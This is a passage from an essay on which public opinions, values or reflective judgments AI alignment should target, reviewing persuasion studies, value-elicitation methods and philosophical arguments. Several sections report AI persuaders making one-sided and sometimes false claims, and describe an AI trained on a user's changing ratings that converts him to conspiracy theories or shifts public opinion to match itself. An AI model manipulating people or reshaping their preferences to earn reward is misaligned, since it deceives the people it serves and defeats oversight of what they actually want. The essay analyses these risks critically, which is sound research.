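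AI models can now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. In a separate test, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, so its effect extended beyond survey answers.

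The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than coached debaters. In the 2025 experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average.

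Persuasion in these experiments looks like reflection, since people heard relevant facts and changed their minds. However, the models selected facts that favoured one side, and some of their claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This does not show that false claims are more convincing than true ones, because a model that makes many more claims may run out of accurate ones.

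The models argued for one side, which may also explain why they moved average opinion when the briefings from deliberative polls did not. A balanced briefing gives people reasons to move in both directions, so it could change many minds and still leave the average unchanged. Even a 200-word written message from an AI shifted opinions by about 7 points.

The effects of persuasion can also persist. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. After ten months, the Dallas participants had moved most of the way back to their original views. The periods are too different for a fair comparison, but how long a change lasts is not good evidence of whether it came from reflection or manipulation.

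### Telling reflection from persuasion

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI systems affect people's opinions. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, either about policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls or, in the control group, about travel. They told the models to act as discussion partners and not to argue for a side. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations about policy. There was no such link in the control group.

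This is encouraging, but two processes can push opinion the same way for different reasons. A political slant shared by the briefings and the models' training data would produce the same results. The match was also incomplete, because the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by an average of 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but stayed about the same after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. They also warn developers not to train models to reproduce the shifts, partly because an AI might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll does.

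A stricter test would run the same deliberation under different organisers. Two committees, one led by supporters of a proposal and the other by opponents, would each prepare a briefing that both committees consider fair. Each briefing would go to one of two groups that start with the same opinions. If the process works through the merits of the arguments, the groups should finish close together. By contrast, if two such groups talked to persuasive AIs arguing for opposite sides, and each AI moved its group by 10 points, the groups would end up 20 points apart. Comparing groups within a single deliberative poll cannot test this, because they all read the same material. Agreement between separate events would not prove that people had reached the right answer, since both groups could share a mistake, but a large gap would show that the organisers' choices had mattered a great deal.

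Gains in knowledge are easier to measure. In the forum on glasses, the share of participants who could define a hallucination (a language model's confident false statement) rose from 38 to 55 per cent, while the share who knew what kind of data such models use rose only from 12 to 13 per cent. Neither fact has much to do with whether schools should set rules for glasses, so a gain on such questions shows that people paid attention, but not that they had better grounds for their views. A better test would cover facts that are awkward for each side. People who have weighed both sides should learn both kinds, while people who have talked to a one-sided persuader should learn mainly the facts that support its side, along with some falsehoods.

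Reflection should also make people less sensitive to wording. If they have already thought about both the need for help and the waste in existing programmes, reading "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" is less likely to bring new considerations to mind. Researchers could test this by giving two equivalent wordings to random halves of the participants, before and after deliberation, and checking whether the gap between their answers shrinks. Fishkin and colleagues gave everyone the same wording, so their results cannot show whether this happens. The forum on glasses comes a little closer, because people rated the same three proposals for the present and for a future in which such glasses are common. On the proposal that glasses should ask permission before recording, the average ratings for the two periods were almost identical before deliberation and 0.4 points apart afterwards.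 This is hardly evidence of instability, since a different future may call for different rules.

Finally, researchers could ask people later whether they stand by their new view. This differs from checking whether they still hold it, since someone may keep an opinion after forgetting that it came from a false claim, or lose one after forgetting a good argument. For a better test, researchers would tell people how their view had changed and what had changed it, including any instructions given to the AI and any errors in what it told them. Someone who had reflected could then keep the new answer, while someone who had been misled would have a reason to take it back. In July 2020, researchers could have asked the Dallas participants to review the arguments from the weekend and say which of their two answers they preferred.

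## Methods that collect reasons and values instead of verdicts

A deliberative poll still ends with a questionnaire, so it collects verdicts, though perhaps better-informed ones. Other researchers ask people for the reasons or values behind their verdicts and propose training models on those. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people hold their reasons before an interview but form their verdicts during it, the reasons could be more stable than the verdicts.

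### Public statements turned into principles

Anthropic made an early attempt in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. In ordinary Constitutional AI, the developer writes a short list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge responses during training, in place of human raters. In the collective version, members of the American public submitted statements on the online platform Pol.is and voted on one another's. Pol.is identifies statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree, and these became the basis for the principles.

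Statements that nearly everyone supports tend to be vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, quotes "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing" from the exercise. Two people can both vote for the second statement and want the AI to behave in opposite ways. They are also voting on someone else's wording, so response effects can distort their votes just as they distort poll answers.

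The project has had few direct successors. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found no other step towards public participation in Constitutional AI, and they note that the project included only US citizens. Neither OpenAI's 2025 exercise nor Anthropic's later discussions with religious communities asked the public to propose principles.

### From an interview to a moral graph

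Klingefjord and colleagues designed moral graph elicitation to get more specific answers. They define a value as a criterion for choosing that a person cares about for its own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want one that is open for business and suits an intimate conversation. The wish for intimacy is a value, while being open is only a practical requirement.

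In their trial, each participant chose one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant gave a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so.

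The chatbot then summed up the answers on a "values card", which has a title, a short instruction and a list of things the person pays attention to when choosing. The list is meant to show what the person means by a word like "honesty". One person's card might be about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, and another's about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Software merged cards that meant the same thing.

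Next, participants compared values by reading three stories each, written by GPT-4, about people who had moved from one value to another, and saying whether each person had become wiser. Becoming wiser here meant that the new value made the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it with something else. For example, participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser about motivating a child, since both values are meant to produce a sense of achievement and curiosity does this better.

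If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context in which it applied. The resulting network is the moral graph. They found the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, which gives a value more credit for improving on another value that is itself an improvement. If people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and a third value wiser than curiosity, the third value also benefits from the votes for curiosity over discipline.

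The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics, who typically took 15 minutes each. About 97 per cent of them finished with a card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair. The method also scored higher on questions about legitimacy than two Pol.is exercises that Klingefjord and colleagues ran with 300 people each.

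The graph can also give weight to experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

However, the interview can lose the reason a person started with. One participant wrote that the girl should not have an abortion because life is sacred to God and the baby feels pain and has a soul. After questions about her own past and her faith, she received a card called "Religious Adherence", with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The card did not mention the sanctity of life or the baby's pain. She said three times that she could accept it only for Christians, but the transcript shows no change to the card. Klingefjord and colleagues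 present this kind of questioning as a way past ideological slogans. A reason for opposing abortion is not always a reason for a chatbot to give particular advice, but the sanctity of life was probably her main consideration, and training a model on her card would leave it out.

The comparison of values still relies on verdicts, because participants answer yes, no or not sure to a question about a story. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. People also tend to agree with what a questioner suggests. Researchers could test for this by giving half the participants a story in which the same person changes in the opposite direction. If a majority called that change wiser too, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

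*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) develops the approach into "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, but not which values people should hold, much as a grammar limits how sentences are formed but not what people say. Preferences carry too little information for this purpose, because someone's choice of career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Plain text can be too vague, since an instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an AI should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

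Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure. A developer can restrict what values may be about, as the values cards do, require that a value or norm come from real practices and moral situations, check that it remains useful across many people and situations, or accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. The last would be especially useful for unstable opinions, because it could distinguish changes a person would endorse from drift. But they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and present no new interviews. They hope to separate enduring values from fleeting preferences, which assumes that the values people report in interviews endure.

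### A dialogue that becomes a reward model

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) uses dialogue to build a separate reward model for each person. The person names a value, such as respect, and explains whether a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour show it. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others to consider. If this changes the person's definition, they revise their answers. The system then asks about the example it is least sure of. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour.

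In the first of two studies, 21 people defined respectful behaviour for an agent that gathered apples near other agents' orchards. They then labelled 50 examples for testing. The dialogue-based models scored 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for models that received people's explanations without the reflective exchange. (The score gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50 per cent.) In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk, and the corresponding scores were 65 and 53 per cent.

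Small neural networks trained on 30 ordinary labels from each person scored lower than the dialogue in the apple study (59 per cent) but much higher in the car study (79 per cent). The dialogue used only four to six examples per person, so it can save a lot of labelling. The dialogue seems most useful when people disagree, as they did about respect, where a single network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. The samples were small and made up of university participants, and the system used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

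The dialogue also changed what some people meant by respect. Seven of the 21 revised their definitions during conversations that averaged 16 minutes, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider. They labelled the test examples straight afterwards, so part of the method's advantage could come from people adopting the system's suggestions and labelling accordingly. Blair and colleagues did not ask them to label the examples again later, which would have shown whether the new definitions lasted.

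### Wishes with conditions

The PRISM survey, which also supplied the ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, asked people to describe in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the 1,500 answers, from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, made in 49 per cent of answers, and every other value appeared in fewer than a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims backed by expert sources, others wanted all sides of an argument, and a few wanted facts that "people don't like".

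Many wishes came with conditions. One person wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and another did not want the AI to sound human "unless otherwise asked". People can state such exceptions in a written answer, but not by choosing the politer of two responses. A reward model could still learn an exception from such choices, because its input includes the user's message, but only if developers knew to collect comparisons both with and without the request. The survey invited people to say how the AI should behave in different contexts, so the answers do not show how often people would add conditions unprompted.

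Open answers also reveal disagreements that an average would hide. Of the people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57 per cent wanted it and 33 per cent rejected it. In a sample of 50 conversations, two people preferred the response with the most factual errors, probably without noticing them. Training a model on their ratings would have favoured factual errors, the opposite of what most people say they want.

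But such answers are hard to turn into data. When two people independently sorted a tenth of the answers into values, their agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When coders disagree this much, a person's reasons could appear to change between interviews even if the person gave the same answer both times.

### Whether reasons are steadier than verdicts

Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed each participant once, Blair and colleagues held one dialogue with each, and PRISM asked its open question once. None of them tested whether different wording would have drawn out different reasons. So nobody has measured whether the values or reasons these methods collect are more stable than verdicts.

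The closest evidence comes from *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes* (Hobbs and Green, 2025), which studied American panels that answered the same open questions two or four years apart. The questions asked, for example, why people liked or disliked a political party or the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law. Hobbs and Green argue that people start from a general attitude and then pick a specific statement to stand in for it. Someone who dislikes the law might mention "socialism" in one interview and the requirement to buy insurance in the next.

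They tested this by measuring the broad theme of an answer as well as its exact words. Their method would classify "they spend too much" as being about waste, because people who mention waste use similar words. Broad themes and common words recurred more reliably than rare words and narrow topics. This suggests that a developer could recover the general direction of people's reasons but should not rely too heavily on the particular reason someone gives. That is a problem for values cards, which are useful because they are specific.

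Hobbs and Green set out to compare ways of analysing open-ended answers, not to test reasons against verdicts. They also asked their question about the health law after people had said whether they favoured it, so people with a steady verdict would give steady reasons just by defending it.

A direct test would ask one random group for a verdict and another for reasons, then ask both again a month later. The comparison would need to allow for chance, because two yes-or-no verdicts are much more likely to match by chance than two of 85 values cards. Suppose people repeat their verdict 77 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. That is 54 per cent of the way from chance to perfect consistency. If two interviews produced the same card by chance 2 per cent of the time, the cards would need a repeat rate of only 55 per cent to be equally stable.

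An AI interviewer may also change the values it asks about. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 Americans other people's dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city away from a partner. Some discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. Others read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. On a questionnaire afterwards, those who had talked to an AI put more weight on personal interests, such as achievement, relative to concern for others and tradition, than those who had read the summary. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale.

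The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, so the conversations probably didn't change anyone's lasting values. But a values interview records what people say during or just after the conversation, when the shift is largest. All three AIs also moved people in the same direction, so interviewing more people would not cancel the error. The conversations were about dilemmas rather than the participants' own values, and an interviewer with different instructions might have a smaller or larger effect.

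Different methods can also produce different accounts of the same person's values. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports only a moderate correlation, about .58, between the values an AI inferred from people's casual chats and their own questionnaire answers. The AI did worse on values that had never come up in conversation. An interview about abortion and one about homework could similarly miss different things a person cares about.

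In the moral graph trial, participants were as likely to endorse cards from other scenarios as from their own, at about 38 per cent for each. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. The result may also mean that many cards are general enough to suit almost any situation, and it does not show that someone would produce the same card twice.

### The problem of weights

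Even perfectly steady reasons would not settle what an AI should do, because two people can have the same reasons and weigh them differently. Suppose Daniel, another hypothetical respondent, has the same three reasons as Ruth, who worries about cruelty to her neighbour, unfairness to people who waited for visas, and her brother's wages. A simple model of their answers is

$$P(\text{yes})=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i c_i\Big),$$

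where $c_i$ is +1 for a reason in favour of legal status and −1 for a reason against, $w_i$ is the weight the person gives it, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the reward model.

| | Cruelty (for) | Unfairness (against) | Wages (against) | Total | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 2 | 2 | +1 | 73% |
| Daniel | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| Ruth, after a news story about the visa queue | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 27% |

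An interviewer who only listed Ruth's and Daniel's reasons would record the two as identical, though they usually give opposite answers. Ruth's answer is also likely to change after the news story, even though she has the same reasons as before. If most people change their answers this way, a developer who collects their reasons does not capture what makes their answers unstable.

Some evidence suggests that people change how much weight they give each feature. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, participants saw the same eight features every time, so new information about the patients can't explain why they changed their answers to repeated cases. Several people's estimated weights shifted between sessions, although noisy choices probably account for some of this.

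The gambling experiments that Slovic reviewed support the same conclusion, because the size of the prize counted for more when players priced a bet than when they chose between bets. Likewise, the questionnaire in Rahman and colleagues' experiment measures the relative importance of values, which is close to measuring weights, and the answers changed after a ten-minute chat.

A developer could ask people for their weights, but answers to "How important is this to you?" are open to the same response effects as other survey answers. People also may not weigh reasons in a fixed way. In Blair and colleagues' studies, most participants used rules to combine features, such as considering one feature only when another did not decide the matter. Unlike a list of features, a transcript can record such a rule if the person states it. But in the hardest cases, where the weights matter most, some participants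 said they had decided by instinct.

Sometimes an AI can avoid choosing between conflicting reasons by finding an option that satisfies all of them. Klingefjord and colleagues use the moral graph in a similar way, to find a value that shows how to balance two others. They say they had to leave a conflict unresolved in only about 4 per cent of cases. However, participants in the homework scenario could not say whether igniting curiosity or fostering a healthy family environment was wiser, because each was important in its own way. A chatbot advising a tired parent at bedtime may have to favour one of them. For conflicts that the graph cannot resolve, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest either giving people separate, personalised models or choosing between the values by a method such as voting, which would mean collecting verdicts again.

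## Which target has authority: the philosophical arguments

Even if researchers knew everything about Ruth's view on legal status for undocumented immigrants, a developer would still have to decide whether an AI should follow the yes she gave on Tuesday, the no she would give after a weekend of reading and discussion, or her reasons and how heavily she weighs each one. Asking people in another survey which they would prefer wouldn't settle the question, because someone would still have to decide how much those answers count.

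### Taking people at their word

The case for expressed answers doesn't require the answers to be wise or stable. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has an equal claim to a say in matters that affect them all.
2. Anyone who replaces people's answers with what they "really" think becomes their guardian, and guardians can abuse that power or simply get people wrong.
3. Anyone can check a count of answers, but nobody can check a claim about what people would have said in other circumstances.
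4. A developer who wants an AI to follow the public should therefore use the answers people actually give.

Elections rest on similar reasoning. Officials count a vote even if the voter chose on a whim and would have chosen differently the day before. Letting somebody correct the votes would be far more dangerous than counting some that don't reflect a lasting preference.

But a poll lacks some of the protections of an election. Voters know the question weeks in advance and hear both sides campaign, while a pollster calls without warning and chooses the wording, order and options. In Rugg's experiment, the choice between "forbid" and "allow" changed the result by 21 points. If answers depend on how the question is asked, the pollster has some of the power that the argument was supposed to deny to guardians.

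This objection is serious, but it applies less to a pollster who publishes the wording. Critics could read Morris's "amnesty" question, object to it and run their own poll with different words. They can't do that with a private guess about what Ruth would think if she knew more. The demand for results that anyone can check is therefore a good reason to publish answers to several wordings rather than a single percentage.

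Equal standing supports using expressed answers less than it first seems to, because it requires Ruth's view to count as much as Daniel's but doesn't determine which of Ruth's answers is her view. People who favour considered judgments can also count everyone equally. They disagree with supporters of expressed answers about whether anyone can improve on people's answers without becoming their guardian.

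### When the AI can change the answers

Most pollsters gain nothing from a particular answer, but training can reward an AI for changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a man called Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob hates the idea and rates being shown them at −100. Once they have turned him into a believer, he rates the same thing at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, an AI that shows him conspiracy theories at each of $T$ steps collects

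$$-100 + 100(T-1),$$

which is positive from the third step onwards. An AI trained to maximise Bob's ratings as he gives them would therefore convert him.

The same circularity can arise with public opinion. Suppose 61 per cent of the public say yes to a question and a model says yes 75 per cent of the time. Developers could close the gap by retraining the model, but the model could also close it by persuading another 14 per cent of the public to say yes. A score that measures only the gap would count either as complete success, and experiments have shown that AI can shift opinions by about that much. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that a system's success in satisfying expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects people or gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

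One response is to record people's preferences before they use the AI and never update the record. But if Bob was already a believer when the developer recorded his preferences, the AI would try to keep him one and to dispel any doubts he developed. Asking him again every year might not help, because he would probably endorse the beliefs the AI had maintained. Carroll and colleagues add the case of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him however miserable he was.

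"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. All eight either reward unwelcome influence or make the AI so cautious that it is of little use. For example, one of the paper's own proposals lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. In one example, that rules out everything except doing nothing.

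Keswani and colleagues want AI to follow legitimate changes of mind and ignore arbitrary ones, but a developer cannot draw that distinction from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's example, with the same numbers, can also describe influence that most people would welcome. A reluctant pupil whose teacher gets them to love reading also ends up approving of the change. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs a view about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

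The circularity argument is weaker against some uses of polls than others. A model trained once on old Pew surveys cannot change those surveys. The danger arises when training rewards a model for what people say after talking to it, or when developers keep updating the target with the opinions of people who use the model. The argument is not a reason to prefer considered judgments or reasons as a target, because an AI that writes the briefing for a deliberation or conducts the interview about values can influence those too. Whatever the target, the system that has to match it should not also control how people arrive at it.

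### What people would think on reflection

The philosopher John Rawls used "considered judgments" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to mean moral judgments that people make in good conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the person making the judgment should be reasonably well informed, not be frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer.

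Rawls treated these judgments as only a starting point. One then looks for general principles that fit them, and revises either the principles or the judgments when they conflict. Ruth judges that her neighbour should be allowed to stay, but she also accepts the principle that nobody should gain by breaking a rule that others kept. She could give up the judgment, or decide that the principle no longer applies after fifteen years of honest work. She reaches what Rawls called reflective equilibrium when her judgments and principles agree after she has considered the alternatives and the arguments for them. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle and argument, though Rawls doubted anyone could.

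An argument for considered judgments as the target could go like this:

1. People often answer in haste, without relevant facts, or under the influence of wording that they would themselves consider irrelevant.
2. They would rather be represented by the answer they would give without these influences.
3. A fair process of reflection can remove most of the influences without adding new ones.
4. An AI that follows considered judgments is therefore more faithful to people than one that follows their first answers.

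Fishkin's deliberative polls give this argument a democratic form, because random selection gives everyone an equal chance of taking part. Fishkin treats the results as a policy recommendation to the rest of the public, because people like them chose the policy under better conditions. He does not offer the results as a forecast of public opinion.

That is a good reason to listen to the participants, but it doesn't justify treating everyone else as having agreed with them. A Republican who stayed home while others changed their minds about refugees in Dallas could fairly say that they had heard arguments she hadn't, and she might want to hear them too. But she has not authorized the participants to change her answer, and neither has anyone else unless the public agreed in advance to accept the result.

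As the first step in his method, Rawls suggested discarding judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence. *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, also excludes judgments that are not stable over time. If Freeder and colleagues are right about how few people have stable views, a developer who discarded unstable judgments would start by excluding most of the public.

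The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers Joseph Raz and Carl Knight have both objected to discarding uncertain judgments. Raz argues that such judgments may well be rejected during reflection, but that this is no reason to exclude them beforehand. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who also feels, without much confidence, that equality has some appeal. Discarding the uncertain judgment would leave this person with only their prejudice to reflect on. The objection seems right, particularly for a method meant to let people change their minds.

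The claim that reflection removes irrelevant influences is the weakest part of the argument. Rawls accepted that people's conclusions may depend on the judgments they start with and the course their reflection takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study in which the order and framing of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. Defenders of the method reply that people who know about order effects can allow for them. But Ruth could know that order matters in general and still not know whether it has moved her towards yes or no.

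If Ruth could reach either answer by careful reflection, depending on which argument she met first, there is no single fact about what she would think on reflection. A philosopher can accept this; T. M. Scanlon, for instance, is willing to say that two conflicting conclusions may be equally justified. It is a bigger problem for a developer, because whoever chooses the order of the arguments may also be choosing the answer. The organiser of a deliberation has the same kind of power as a pollster who chooses between the words "forbid" and "allow".

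### Whether a better-informed self still speaks for the person

Philosophers have asked a similar question about what is good for a person. Satisfying people's actual desires is not always good for them, as when someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water. Full-information theories therefore define a person's good as what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that rational desires are those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts and to sound reasoning.

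A fully informed version of a person may not want things that are good for the actual person. It may be good for Ruth to look up when a film starts, but a fully informed Ruth would already know and have no wish to look it up. In 1986, Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, Ruth's good is what her informed self would want her to want in her actual situation. These are theories about a person's own good, and Ruth's opinion on immigration may have little to do with her own good. They matter here because they are the most carefully developed attempts to work out what someone would want if they knew more.

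Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. The pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author set out four of Sobel's objections in an article on the forum LessWrong. One is that a person has many informed selves, who may disagree. Ruth's outlook changes over time, so she has an informed self for each stage of her life. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trading off their views.

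Two more objections depend on Sobel's claim that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. A fully informed adviser would then have to live a life, forget it, live the next, and eventually remember them all. But remembering a monk's life after living a gambler's may be nothing like living as a monk. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Finally, an adviser who had known near-perfection might regard Ruth's ordinary life as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

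Most survey questions are less demanding. A person can judge whether a city should have more car-free streets without living every possible life, though it might help to have relied on both a car and a wheelchair. But the problem of too many voices still applies directly, because someone has to decide which informed version of Ruth counts.

Connie Rosati makes a different objection, that even a coherent informed self may have no authority over the actual person. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997) writes in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that Rosati thinks the theory identifies people with their present motivations, although they may have ideals about who to become that conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies that such ideals can count as part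 of a person's motivation. That reply helps if Ruth already has the ideals, but not if she would acquire them only by learning things that turned her into someone she now finds alien.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, suggests a more modest standard. Ruth's informed self could not reasonably want her to want something she had no rational way of coming to want, so its recommendations are limited by the information it could reliably convey to her. For AI, this would mean that a system should not act on Ruth's supposed better judgment unless it could explain to her how she would reach it. This standard lets Ruth object, though it gives up some of the benefit of full information.

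### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to AI is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would use this first step to find out what kind of system people would want next, which might be entirely different.

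His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. A comment under the LessWrong article suggests that an AI might work this out by modeling how Fred makes decisions, separating his values from his factual beliefs, replacing those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and running the model again. This is easy for a diamond in a box but harder for political opinions, because Ruth's belief that her brother's wages will fall is tied to her loyalty to him.

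Yudkowsky named three ways in which extrapolating people's wishes could give an unclear result. Spread is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict each other, and distance is how hard they would be to explain to that person today. In his view, the AI should leave options open where people's future choices are unpredictable, and wait for them to decide. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

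This sensibly treats unstable opinions as a reason for caution. But Yudkowsky also allowed a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people to outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. That conflicts with equal standing if some groups have had less chance than others to form clear opinions. The programmers would at least get no extra vote. He soon had doubts about the rules for weighing agreement, and the published essay describes itself as "already obsolete".

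The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: nobody knows how to build such a system, and human values may not converge. Carroll and colleagues treat the proposal as choosing one privileged set of preferences by which to judge everything. That choice still needs a justification. Even if it is justified, the AI might serve those preferences by turning the person into someone who no longer has them, as with Derek the poet.

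crazy88 and the co-author consider using a parliament to deal with disagreement between a person's possible selves. The AI simulates versions of Ruth that start at different ages and develop along different paths, then has them vote and make deals. No version has to live several lives and forget them, so this avoids three of Sobel's four objections. The informed selves might still look down on her ordinary life, and a careless choice of members could include many who had gone mad. The authors reply that the parliament is meant to help the AI learn about Ruth's values, not to define them, so it can be useful without being perfect. That is fair, but the outcome would still depend on the voting rule.

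Yudkowsky himself makes one of the strongest arguments against acting on distant extrapolations. He writes that in ordinary life, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow the friend's true will over the friend's protests. He thought different precautions would apply to an AI, partly because obeying a dangerous wish to the letter could kill the person who made it. But an AI's developers are people too, and the public would have to trust their claim that the system had extrapolated correctly.

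### Reasons, and who weighs them

Targeting people's considerations looks like a way to avoid both guardians and accidents of wording. The argument has these steps:

1. Ruth's reasons, including her neighbour's situation and her brother's wages, are her own.
2. A new wording can change which reason comes to mind while leaving all of them in place.
3. Whatever survives a change of wording has a better claim to be her view than whatever does not.
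4. An AI that wants to be faithful to Ruth should therefore serve her reasons.

The second step is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that people's reasons are steadier than their verdicts. The third step is doubtful as a general rule. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) also wants an aligned system to give reasons that survive changes in framing. This test helps expose arguments that depend on wording, but a prejudice can survive every rewording, and someone may have a new and better thought only when a question happens to prompt it.

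People's reasons aren't entirely their own either. In Zaller's theory, people pick up many of their considerations from political leaders. Developers can still use these reasons, since everyone learns most of their reasons from somebody, but they would be wrong to prefer reasons to verdicts on the grounds that reasons are free of outside influence.

The main objection is that someone must weigh Ruth's reasons when they conflict. If she weighs them, the developer is back to relying on her verdict, and if the AI weighs them, the AI or its developer becomes her guardian. An option that satisfied all her reasons would avoid the problem, but there is no such option in a plain choice between legal status and deportation.

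### Following a procedure

A developer could follow the result of a fair procedure instead of looking for people's true opinion. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that keeping AI aligned as attitudes and laws change may require repeatedly consulting the people affected, for example through votes, and updating the AI's behaviour to match. It also describes research in which AI agents propose rules for collective decisions and people vote on the results.

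This answer works well even when opinions are unstable. A government can take office after a close election even if many voters would have chosen differently a week later. Its authority comes from the election rules, which include another election in a few years, so nobody has to claim that 51 per cent of voters have a deep and lasting preference for it. An AI company could similarly follow a vote until the next one, without claiming to know what people really think.

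But people also have to choose the procedure. If they choose it by voting, someone has already chosen voting and worded the ballot. The regress has to end somewhere, and the obvious place is a procedure that people accept even when they lose.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested whether such acceptance exists. Their first survey asked roughly 1,000 Americans whether good policies come from procedures such as democracy or debate between experts. People mostly agreed that they do, and on average still agreed when told to imagine that a procedure in an ideal future society would produce the opposite of their own view. Most also expected the results of these procedures to move closer to their own opinions, which makes agreeing easier.

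In a follow-up, new wordings made little difference to the results, but agreement fell when the question specified that the decision would go against the participant's view on abortion, when the decision makers had different political or moral views, and when participants were reminded of human flaws. It fell a great deal when the decision makers were wise and benevolent AIs instead of wise and benevolent people.

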